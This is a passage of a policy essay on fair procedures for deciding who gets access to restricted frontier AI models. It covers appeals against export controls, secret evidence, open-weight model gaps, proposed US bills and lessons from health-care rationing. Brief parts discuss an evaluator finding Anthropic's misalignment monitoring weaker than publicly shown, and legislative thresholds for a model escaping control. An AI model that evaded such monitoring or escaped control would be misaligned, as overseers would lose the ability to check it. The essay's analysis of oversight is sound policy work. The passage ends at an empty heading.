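American courts offer little help, because the constitutional right to due process (fair treatment before the loss of life, liberty or property) binds governments and not private companies. Even against a government, a new applicant would struggle. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe the case of David Roth, whose state university declined to renew his one-year teaching contract without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that the university did not owe him a reason, because his contract had ended and he had only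 hoped for another. A hospital applying for a model for the first time is in a similar position. A hospital that already has access under a fixed agreement has a stronger claim, which gives companies and officials a reason to prefer wording like "sole discretion".

### What a restricted developer can do

A developer whose model the US government restricts has more formal rights. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" by its actions appeal within 45 days, under its *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules. The bureau must decide within a "reasonable time" and give its reasons in writing, which neither AI company promises. The appellant can ask for a hearing but has no right to one.

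Some decisions can't be appealed, including regulations, penalties and refusals to take a company off certain blacklists. These exceptions don't include letters like the one Anthropic received on 12 June, so the company could probably have appealed. A customer that lost access might have been able to argue that it too was directly affected.

An appeal would probably have achieved little. The head of the bureau decides appeals or delegates them to another official there. Kessler was its head in June, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had signed the letter, so Anthropic would have been asking Kessler to overrule his own boss. The restriction would have stayed in force during the appeal unless Kessler suspended it. Anthropic had until 27 July to file, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June after direct talks with the company. A smaller developer without such access to officials would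 have depended much more on the formal process.

Judges have limited power to review export controls. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people ask a court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary. U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts export controls from that part of the act, with two exceptions, and from its requirement to consult the public on new rules. A developer can still generally argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but these claims are harder to win than a claim that the decision was unreasonable.

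The executive order of 2 June gives developers even less to appeal against. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, and that officials have to share their test results only "as appropriate". A developer that doesn't know how its model scored can't easily show that the score was wrong. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee judicial review of any restriction on a model, whichever legal power the government uses, and to consider creating a way to overturn restrictions itself.

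### Answering evidence that stays secret

Governments will sometimes have evidence, such as a spy's report, that they can't safely show to the person it concerns. US export rules let the government show classified evidence to a judge without the other side seeing it. The judge may then hear only the government's interpretation of it. Two cases from 2014 show how someone can answer at least part of a secret case against them.

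Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small firms that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which checks foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the firms without showing the company the evidence. In Ralls v CFIUS, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted that it could not review the president's national security judgement, but said it could review whether the process was fair. It held that the government owed Ralls notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but could keep the classified evidence secret.

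Latif v Holder concerned the no-fly list, which bars suspected terrorists from aircraft. Airlines had refused to let thirteen people board, and when they complained, the government would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list. Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, ruled that this was unconstitutional, because officials could list someone on fairly weak evidence and a person who didn't know the reason couldn't correct a mistake. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and to give them enough of the reasons to respond. It could do this through an unclassified summary, or by showing secret material to a lawyer with a security clearance. She allowed it to withhold more in particular cases if it had to. That October, the government told seven of the thirteen that they weren't on the list.

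The same steps would have been possible in June 2026. The Commerce Department could have given Anthropic a one-paragraph summary of what it believed Fable 5 could do and why that was worse than what other models could do. Anthropic later answered roughly that question with its tests of older and weaker models. Given the summary and a few days, it could have done so before switching off two models for everyone. Officials might reply that they couldn't wait, and American law does let a government act first in an emergency, but it should then hear the other side promptly.

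A summary could also help an applicant whom a company suspects of being a front for someone else. If the company wrote that it could not establish who controls the applicant, an honest applicant would know to send its ownership records.

These cases have limits. Ralls owned the wind farm companies and the travellers had a recognised interest in being able to fly, but a hospital outside an access programme has neither kind of claim. Proper process also did not guarantee Ralls the result it wanted, and it eventually sold the wind farms under a settlement. A summary of reasons can also be too vague to answer. In 2019 another appeals court approved the government's revised no-fly list procedure, although officials still withheld some of their reasons. The Latif plaintiffs sued in 2010 and did not win until four years later.

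### The open-weight gap as a clock

Attackers can download open-weight models, so the gap between these and the best closed models gives a rough idea of how long defenders keep a head start.

The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) found a gap of only about three months between the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best closed models available to the public. Raschka used general benchmark scores, so Epoch's estimate is the better guide to how long attackers will have to wait. The gap behind a restricted model could also be longer than Raschka found, because a restricted model may be ahead of everything the public can use. Still, his figure is a warning that the head start might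 last only about three months.

The table shows how much of the head start various procedures would use up, counting three months as 91 days and six and a half months as 198 days.

| Procedure | Time taken | Share of a 3-month head start | Share of a 6.5-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reapplying for Anthropic's Defense Access, at target speed | 9 days | 10% | 5% |
| Reapplying for Anthropic's Red Team Access, at target speed | 21 days | 23% | 11% |
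| Time allowed to file an export-control appeal | 45 days | 49% | 23% |
| NICE appeal, up to publication of the result | 19 weeks | 146% | 67% |
| Ralls, from the president's order to the appeals court's ruling | 655 days | 720% | 331% |

A hospital that won an appeal as slow as NICE's would have at most a third of the head start left, and one that won in court would have none. To use no more than a tenth of the head start, an appeal would have to finish within about nine days on Raschka's estimate, or 20 on Epoch's. A tenth is arbitrary, but it suggests a target of about two weeks. The applicant could have one week to reply to the company's reasons, and a second reviewer could have another week to decide.

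A two-week appeal is generous only if the refusal comes early. Time is counted from when the first defenders get the model, so a hospital that applies five months later has about six weeks left, and the appeal would take a third of that time. By then the company would do better to admit borderline applicants than to spend time arguing with them.

#### Choosing an end date

A company could use the same estimates to set dates for the restriction itself. It could review the restriction after three months, in case open models catch up as fast as Raschka's figure implies, and let it lapse after about six months unless it publishes reasons for an extension. Anthropic selected its first Mythos partners on 7 April and opened Mythos to ordinary applicants on 6 October. That is close to the schedule Epoch's estimate would have produced, whether or not the company had the gap in mind. But organisations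 outside the programme in April had no date to plan around. A hospital that knew it would get the model in October could have hired someone to fix the flaws it expected to find.

Any fixed date will be somewhat wrong, because the gap is an average over many tasks and can change. The company could also promise to end the restriction early if an open model matches the restricted one on a named test. It could use a result like Anthropic's published count of Firefox exploits. If the company published enough about the test for others to repeat it, anyone with enough computing power could download an open model and try to match the count. The company would have to name the test at the start, because otherwise it could wait six months and pick one on which open models still did badly.

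Governments could put end dates on their restrictions too. The Center for American Progress says any presidential power to restrict a model should be temporary. It describes two bills before Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

Mark and Scher propose expiry for nearly the opposite purpose. They discuss a scheme in which developers need a licence to release a model, and suggest that licences lapse unless renewed in time, so that nobody acquires a permanent right to one. Official delay would then take a model off the market, whereas delay in renewing a restriction would end officials' power to withhold it. The better default depends on whether wrongly withholding the model or wrongly releasing it would do more harm. If a model might cause a catastrophe, it is probably safer to require the developer to reapply. If hospitals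 need a tool that attackers can nearly match, it makes more sense to put the burden of renewal on whoever wants to deny hospitals access.

### Dangers that outlast the gap

The main objection to automatic expiry is that some dangers remain after other developers have matched the restricted model's abilities. A criminal who can't afford the hardware to run a large open-weight model might still use a closed model on a cheap subscription. Lifting the restriction on the closed model could add attackers even though the two models had the same abilities. Monitoring by the developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

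A head start also doesn't help protect some targets. Software companies can repair a flaw in weeks, but some equipment in power stations and hospitals will never get a patch, so it will be as vulnerable after six months as on the first day. Biology is a more extreme case, since nobody can patch human bodies against a new pathogen, and developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone could take much longer than the gap between open and closed models. Giving someone who wants to make a pathogen another source of help is bad even if other sources exist.

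Developers could also use each other as an excuse to drop safeguards. If each one does so because a rival's model is nearly as capable, they could all end up with weaker safeguards than any of them would have chosen alone.

These are good reasons to keep some restrictions, but weaker reasons to keep defenders waiting. If an open model can already find the flaws in a hospital's old equipment, refusing the hospital a better model won't protect it, and the hospital may need that model to work out which machines to disconnect.

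A company or government could answer the objection by stating, when it imposes a restriction, whether it is giving defenders time or guarding against a lasting danger. The first kind of restriction would end on a set date. The second would continue, but whoever imposed it would have to justify it again at fixed intervals with current evidence. To make it harder to call every danger a lasting one, the company or government should have to identify what can't be repaired in time, such as a particular type of hospital scanner, and apply the longer restriction only to work that could endanger it. A vetted defender who wants to check an ordinary web server would then not have to wait because of the scanners.

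## Making the procedure binding

Suppose Anthropic promised every refused applicant reasons and a two-week appeal. It could withdraw the promise a month later, or leave it on the website and ignore it whenever reviewers were busy. Daniels and Sabin's enforcement condition requires someone to make sure that decision-makers publish their reasons, follow their criteria and honour appeals.

Whoever enforces the procedure must be able to find out about a breach and act on it, but people who can do one often can't do the other. A company's reviewers may know that a colleague broke the rules for a large customer, but they can't overrule their managers. A judge can overrule the managers, but only in a case that somebody brings, and a hospital that was refused access won't know that the large customer got special treatment.

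| | Who can detect a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company's own staff | Whatever its managers choose, including a change to the rule |
| Outside audit | Auditors, if they can see individual files | A critical report; a penalty only if a law or contract provides one |
| Statute | A regulator with the power to demand records | Fines or binding orders |
| Courts | Someone who was harmed, knows it and can afford to sue | A binding order or damages, often late |

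### How binding is NICE?

The English health service is normally required by law to fund a treatment that NICE recommends, usually within three months. A local manager can't refuse the treatment for lack of money, and a patient could go to court if one did. Breaches are also easy to detect, because NICE's recommendations are public, doctors know when they can't prescribe a drug, and manufacturers notice missing sales. If an AI company keeps its approvals and refusals private, outsiders can't monitor its access decisions in this way.

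The duty applies only when NICE approves a drug. Ministers can pay for drugs that NICE has rejected, and from 2011 to 2016 they did so through the Cancer Drugs Fund, after patient groups and newspapers attacked NICE for refusing expensive cancer drugs. The fund cost £1.27 billion, according to *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* by Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues (2017). They examined 47 uses of drugs that the fund covered, 26 of which NICE had already rejected. Trials had shown longer survival for only 18 of the 47, with a median gain of 3.1 months. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that the fund had not delivered meaningful value to patients or society.

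A drug can relieve symptoms without prolonging life, so the other 29 uses weren't necessarily worthless. But to meet even NICE's upper limit of £30,000 per QALY, the fund would have needed to produce about 42,000 QALYs, which seems unlikely given those results. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found in 2015 that officials lacked the data to tell how the fund had affected patients' survival. In 2016 the government put NICE in charge of deciding which drugs could enter the fund.

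An AI access procedure that binds a company only when it refuses someone could miss improper approvals. A refused firm may complain, but a firm that gets access through a friendly executive or official won't. Whoever enforces the procedure should therefore check approvals as well as refusals.

Politicians can also change NICE's standard. In December 2025 the UK agreed with the United States to raise NICE's normal limit from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000, as part of a deal that spared British medicines from American tariffs. The health department also proposed giving ministers a legal power to direct NICE on the limit. At the new upper limit, a drug that gives patients half a QALY more than the old treatment can cost £17,500 more, up from £15,000. Unless the health budget grows to match, other patients will lose care worth the difference.

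NICE is therefore independent in judging a drug, but much less so in setting the standard it uses. That division is defensible, because elected politicians should answer for how much a country spends on medicines. Their reason in this case, avoiding tariffs, is more doubtful because it has little to do with patients' needs, though ministers could reply that patients benefit from a healthy drug industry. But they changed a published number, and anyone can work out what the change will cost. By contrast, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5 in June, he used an unpublished list of names.

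### What could bind an AI company

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own access rules and can change them at any time, as Anthropic did when it removed its list of factors that count against an applicant.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outsiders examine their work from the inside. In October Anthropic gave six staff of the research group METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

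METR's work shows how much more someone can detect with inside information. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim of a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

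These evaluators' job seems to be judging how dangerous the models are, not rechecking a hospital's application. A company could add this fairly easily by asking an evaluator to do the monthly recheck of random refusals and some approvals. METR's staff are experts on models, so the company might need a different evaluator who knows about hospital security. An evaluator who found a breach could publish it but couldn't make the company reverse a decision, and might hesitate to criticise a company that can end the arrangement.

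A law could remove some of that hesitation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included embedded evaluators with employee-like access among his principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The White House is also pressing for outside scrutiny. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But safety auditors won't necessarily check whether a company treats applicants fairly.

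#### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company promised that spending on its products played no part in access decisions, then quietly gave its biggest customers access first, the FTC could treat that as deception. It could also demand internal documents that a hospital that was refused access would never see.

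But a vague promise, such as Anthropic's two-day target for a decision, is hard to break, and a company that announces a new rule before applying it hasn't deceived new applicants. Relying on the FTC could therefore encourage companies to promise as little as possible.

The FTC is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026) and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The reported topics don't include access decisions, though questions about safeguards could lead to them. The agency's independence is also in doubt because President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025. A company in a dispute with the administration may question the FTC's reasons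 for investigating it.

#### Competition law

A hospital that is refused access has very little recourse under American competition law, because a company acting alone can generally choose its customers. A security firm might have a better case if it makes a code scanner that competes with Anthropic's Claude Security, since Anthropic could gain sales by denying it Mythos. But American courts seldom order a company to help its competitors, and such cases take years. EU law puts more duties on dominant companies, but the firm would first have to show that Anthropic was dominant, which is difficult while OpenAI offers a similar service.

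Competition law might get in the way of a fair procedure. If Anthropic and OpenAI shared a list of applicants they had refused, an honest firm on the list could accuse them of organising a boycott. A joint appeals body would carry less of that risk if it could only overturn refusals, but the companies might still want Congress to confirm that the body was legal.

### The bills in Congress

A statute could give someone outside the company the power to inspect its files and penalise it. Several AI bills were before Congress in late 2026, but the two whose terms are best known deal mainly with when the government may stop a model and do little to settle which defenders may use one.

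Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft on Capitol Hill, and Politico published it on 16 October.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for restricting a model | Imminent risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | Similar thresholds; the risk must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
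| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Judicial review | After a final order | Before any order |
| Reporting | Every order goes to Congress within three days; Commerce publishes final orders | Evaluators report imminent risks to Commerce within 72 hours |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from Commerce | Register with Commerce but certify themselves |
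| Criteria for choosing early users | None | None reported |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would let the secretary restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons". An order could therefore shut out foreign users, as Lutnick's directive did in June, but the secretary would have to follow several steps that Lutnick did not.

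The secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing it. The developer could then ask for a hearing within 10 days and get a decision within 30. The secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. A final order would require written reasons and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding based on current facts.

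The secretary would have to publish final orders, with an explanation for any redaction, but not provisional ones. The June controls lasted 18 days, so they could have begun and ended as a provisional order, and the public would have been entitled to see only the document that lifted them. Courts couldn't review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Only the developer would have a right to a hearing, not, for example, a hospital that lost access while repairing its systems.

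The July text would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a model by giving a different reason, such as the concern about foreign military intelligence in Lutnick's letter. The text would let a developer sue over an unauthorised restriction, but that is little use if the developer prefers to comply, as OpenAI did when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

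The bill could also turn some of a company's own promises into legal duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they make deployment decisions. They would also have to undergo an independent audit every year, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. A company that put its vetting rules in this framework would therefore have to follow them. However, the framework aims to prevent catastrophes, so the penalty would give the company a much stronger reason to keep out impostors than to admit genuine defenders.

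The bill might also not cover some of the models that matter. The July text covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets officials raise that figure but apparently not lower it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations, as its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

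#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before it could block a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available.

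Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the role of the courts in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", but that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses it. Mowshowitz replies that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so officials should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. He considers such a formal power much better than the improvised action against Fable 5.

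Courts can move faster than critics of Anthropic's draft might fear. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts that Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began in February and that Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours. The more important difference between the two proposals is whether the model stays available while the facts are unclear. Under the FRONTIER Act it goes offline and the developer has to argue for its return, while under Anthropic's draft it stays available until the government proves its case. A hospital already using the model to find flaws would probably prefer Anthropic's approach. A hospital without access might prefer the FRONTIER Act's, because otherwise it would face attackers who could use the model.

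It is also unclear how far the draft would have protected anyone from another directive like June's. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. But Cimino wrote that the power to block models would not replace export controls, which Lutnick used. If Cimino is right, the government could avoid the court by using export controls instead.

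Hashim also criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The same could happen with audits of access decisions if companies chose and paid the auditors, so having a regulator assign the auditors would be safer.

#### Where the bills stand

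None of these proposals had become law by early December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Trahan has since revised the bill. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws.

Two stronger bills have joined the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Three House members have published a discussion draft of the other bill, the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident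 reporting.

In September, Senate negotiators had another proposal in draft, which combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill that month. A House Democrat has also proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. That might help the victims of an attack, but it would give developers worried about such lawsuits another reason to refuse borderline applicants.

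Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Could a legal gatekeeper become a political weapon?

Some critics fear that any official power over releases will eventually serve political ends. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, points to China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. A year later it added security assessments for public AI services, and regulators eventually withheld approval from models that didn't also meet their ideological standards. Loesel warns that an American administration could first ask for safeguards against hacking and later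 question why a model disagrees with federal policy. He would rather keep government testing voluntary.

Loesel wrote that in May. The June directive needed no new statute, which suggests that keeping a scheme voluntary doesn't prevent this kind of abuse. The Center for American Progress, which regards the current system as licensing in practice, imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting through a model from a rival his family has invested in, or secretly demanding changes to what a model tells its users. These examples are hypothetical, but under the present arrangements a developer might have no written order to challenge.

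Officials may not even have a rule to break. In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* argued that the administration itself didn't seem to know what a company had to do to win approval. Large companies may be content with this uncertainty. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that firms confident of their influence can gain more from shaping how officials use their discretion than from comprehensive regulation. A small developer or a rural hospital has no such influence and needs a rule it can cite.

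A statute is therefore probably safer than informal power, but how much safer depends on what happens when officials do nothing. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, officials could punish a company by delaying its application. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, a model stays available until the secretary signs an order, which Congress then sees. Loesel's worry is therefore more serious for licensing. Congress could reduce it by automatically approving applications when officials miss a deadline, but then a model might reach the public before anyone had finished testing it.

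Who enforces the procedure also matters. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models. The three main bills would instead put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June directive. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary appoints the official who runs the new regime and can issue an emergency order without that official's agreement.

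The July text would provide one check from outside the administration by letting state attorneys general enforce many of developers' duties. They don't answer to the president, so they could pursue a company he wanted to protect. But a state's case would have to pause if the US attorney general brought one over the same violation.

Congress could also divide the work, as the UK does with NICE. The National Security Agency now both writes the test for dangerous models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, do the assessments, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres work under Defense Department contracts, so they might not seem neutral to Anthropic.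 But with published criteria, a hospital that was refused access could at least show that officials had broken their own rule. It would still need a legal right to challenge the officials, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act gives only to developers.

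## Whether fair procedures change decisions or win acceptance

A binding procedure takes up reviewers' time and limits managers' discretion. It is justified if it leads to better decisions or gives refused applicants reason to accept decisions they dislike. Either can happen without the other, since a committee can explain a bad allocation so well that nobody objects, or improve its allocation and still face protests. Researchers have studied Daniels and Sabin's four conditions working together in several health services, but mostly through case studies, which make it easier to establish that decisions changed than why they changed.

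### Three African districts

In 2006 an EU-funded project called REACT began introducing accountability for reasonableness in one district each in Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia. *The accountability for reasonableness approach to guide priority setting in health systems* (Byskov, Marchal and colleagues, 2014) reports the main results. The researchers first surveyed 2,000 residents of each district and studied how local managers made decisions. In each district, a team of senior health managers and researchers then compared those decisions with the approach's four conditions and tried to fix where they fell short. The project paid for meetings but gave the districts no extra money for health care, so better services would have to come from using existing money differently.

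In mid-2010 the researchers interviewed 54 people about what had changed, 24 of whom belonged to the district health teams that ran the process. The others were mostly administrators, health workers and members of charities or health boards, so the interviews provide little evidence of how ordinary patients saw the process.

| | Mbarali, Tanzania | Malindi, Kenya | Kapiri Mposhi, Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
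| Meetings of the project team | 18 | 3 | Monthly |
| District's chief medical officer | Left near the end | Changed three times | Stayed throughout |
| Final interviews | 22 | 14 | 18 |
| Effect on decisions | More open planning, some new priorities | Very limited | Widest participation, several changed decisions |

#### What changed

In Mbarali, managers visited 12 villages to ask what people needed. Villagers wanted new health facilities, more staff and a better supply of drugs, and the managers used their answers in the district's 2010–11 plan. A senior hospital worker said the plan now also included a washing machine that staff had repeatedly requested. Managers translated the district's priorities into Kiswahili and pinned them to notice boards in hospitals, clinics and village offices.

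The clearest effects were in Kapiri Mposhi. When a large charity suddenly stopped providing HIV treatment there, the managers persuaded other organisations to share the work so that treatment could continue. They also changed how they hired people to spray insecticide against malaria. Some sprayers had performed poorly, which the managers blamed on unclear selection criteria, so they wrote transparent criteria and invited outsiders to help oversee the hiring. By their account, the applicants accepted the results and the new teams did better work. The hiring resembles rationing AI access because the managers were choosing among applicants, but the evidence comes from people who ran the process.

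Zulu, Michelo and colleagues (2014), in *Increased fairness in priority setting processes within the health sector*, describe other changes in the same district. Managers moved one of their two vehicles to a rural area. A health worker described refusing a mosquito net to a chief's wife who wasn't pregnant, because the nets were for pregnant women and young children.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to REACT. Zambia had been decentralising its health service since the early 1990s, and Kapiri Mposhi kept the same committed medical officer throughout. That officer attended the workshop where researchers reviewed their analysis of the interviews, which may have made criticism less likely. All three districts adopted the framework, so the researchers could not compare them with a similar district that had not. The project also ended too soon to show whether patients' health, the quality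 of care or trust in the service had improved.

#### What blocked change

The managers' main obstacle was their lack of control over money. Maluka, Kamuzora and colleagues (2011), in *Implementing accountability for reasonableness framework at district level in Tanzania*, drew on 20 interviews, documents and the notes of a project worker who lived in Mbarali. They found that the central government set budget ceilings, often paid late and had to approve any shift of money to another purpose. One manager told REACT researchers that the team was afraid to announce its priorities in case the money never came and people complained.

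Managers could also claim to include people without doing so. Mbarali's managers planned to invite women, young people and people with HIV to planning meetings, and interviewees said that wider inclusion had made decisions more legitimate. But meeting records showed that managers did not invite the community groups at first. The managers said they needed a senior official's approval and had no money to pay people for attending. The groups did take part in planning for 2011–12. Without the records, the researchers might have reported the planned inclusion as if it had already happened.

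Appeals made little difference in either district. Mbarali had no formal appeals process when Maluka and colleagues did their interviews, but managers had asked the public and hospital staff to comment on the priorities they posted. No one commented, and the managers concluded that people didn't know their rights. Hospital workers told the researchers that staff didn't comment because their bosses might recognise their handwriting. In Kapiri Mposhi, staff and residents found it easier to challenge decisions than before, but most interviewees said that an appeal could not in practice change a decision that cost money.

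REACT shows that managers can open up their meetings and publish their priorities even when money is very short. It was a much weaker test of whether giving people reasons changes anything, because none of the three districts regularly published the reasons and criteria behind its decisions.

### Whole health systems

Other evaluations have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level*, a review of studies of regional health planning, screened about 1,000 papers and found 16 that met its criteria, all of them qualitative case studies. Such studies can explain why an appeals process failed in one district, but they can't estimate how much a typical health service would gain from having one.

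Lindsay Sabik and Reidar Lie compared eight health systems in *Priority setting in health care*. They asked whether each had involved the public, adopted usable principles and changed what the health service did. Norway, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands had set up commissions to write principles, but these principles had little direct effect. One study found that fewer than half of the new medical technologies introduced in Norway between 1993 and 1997 met the national commission's definition of a core service.

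Israel, New Zealand, the UK and Oregon instead set up bodies that made or recommended actual coverage decisions, and these bodies changed practice much more. New Zealand's committee also kept revisiting its decisions. In 1996 it recommended against screening all men for prostate cancer. It began reviewing the question in 2001 and reached the same conclusion in 2004.

These more effective bodies relied mostly on experts, and the public seldom debated the trade-offs. Sabik and Lie conclude that an expert-led process with published reasons and fairly modest public involvement may be enough to win acceptance, though they admit that this goes against most writing on the subject. Their comparison suggests that authority over real decisions mattered more than openness, but it can't establish this because it covers only eight systems, which differ in many other ways.

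#### NICE after twenty years

A body can also adopt the framework and then gradually depart from it. Charlton traced how NICE's rules changed between 1999 and 2018, using 32 policy documents and interviews with eight people who had worked with NICE or watched it closely. The first manual had eight pages of substance, and by 2018 the two that replaced it had 139. More detailed rules can make decisions more consistent, but they leave committees less room to consider what is different about a case.

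In 2008 NICE rejected several drugs for late-stage cancer, and patients and politicians protested. The following year it introduced a rule that in effect raised its cost limit to £50,000 per QALY for drugs that gave dying patients at least about three more months. If £30,000 spent on other patients could have gained them one QALY, they lost about 1.7 QALYs for each one gained at the new limit. People might accept that loss to help the dying, but Charlton found that NICE had never given evidence or theory to support the rule's criteria. The rule also treated a drug that added three months of life the same as one that added five years.

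Charlton concludes that such rules weakened NICE's commitment to relevance and publicity. Some value judgements had become hard for the public to find. For example, NICE's decision to ignore whether a treatment helps people return to productive work was 45 pages into a technical manual. The Citizens Council, which might have debated such questions, had not met since 2015. Charlton studied NICE's policies more than its individual decisions, so committees may have behaved better or worse than one would expect from the policies. A later analysis, *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy*, found that NICE's core values fit together well, but that its overlapping rules for favoured groups produced results that seemed to conflict with its idea of fairness.

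Looser discussion, by contrast, can let personal values influence decisions, as the Seattle dialysis committee showed. *How Is Equity Considered Within National Healthcare Priority Setting?* found that people involved in assessing treatments in Australia valued deliberation, but that its informality let members' own values affect how they treated considerations that are hard to measure.

### Does involving the public make results fairer?

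The World Bank's *Open and inclusive* (2023) claims that fair procedures in health financing can make results more equitable, strengthen the legitimacy of decisions, build trust in authorities and help reforms last. The report drew on a literature review, expert consultations and case studies from several countries.

McCoy, Dellgren and Emanuel (2025), in *What justifies public engagement in health financing decisions?*, point out that only the first of these benefits concerns the decisions themselves, and that the other three depend on how people see the process. They also doubt that involving the public reliably makes results more equitable, and use two of the World Bank's own examples to show why.

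In Israel, organisers recruited members of the public, with extra places for minorities and recent immigrants, and divided them into six groups. Four groups favoured letting patients in public hospitals pay to choose their doctor, and five favoured keeping charges for some services. These groups recognised that both policies could disadvantage poorer patients, but wanted the money for the health system. In Chile, 514 randomly selected people spent three days discussing health and pension policy. They had generally supported better access to care for people with rare diseases before the discussions, but afterwards fewer than half were willing to raise payroll taxes to guarantee it.

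These participants may have been right, but a public panel may not side with the worst-off. A panel on AI access might reasonably decide to protect a cloud provider's millions of customers before a rural hospital. McCoy and colleagues argue that policymakers who want to prioritize equity should write it into their policies and defend it openly, and should consult the public to learn what people value. An AI company that wanted to protect small hospitals could do the same by reserving places for them.

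### Whether people accept a refusal

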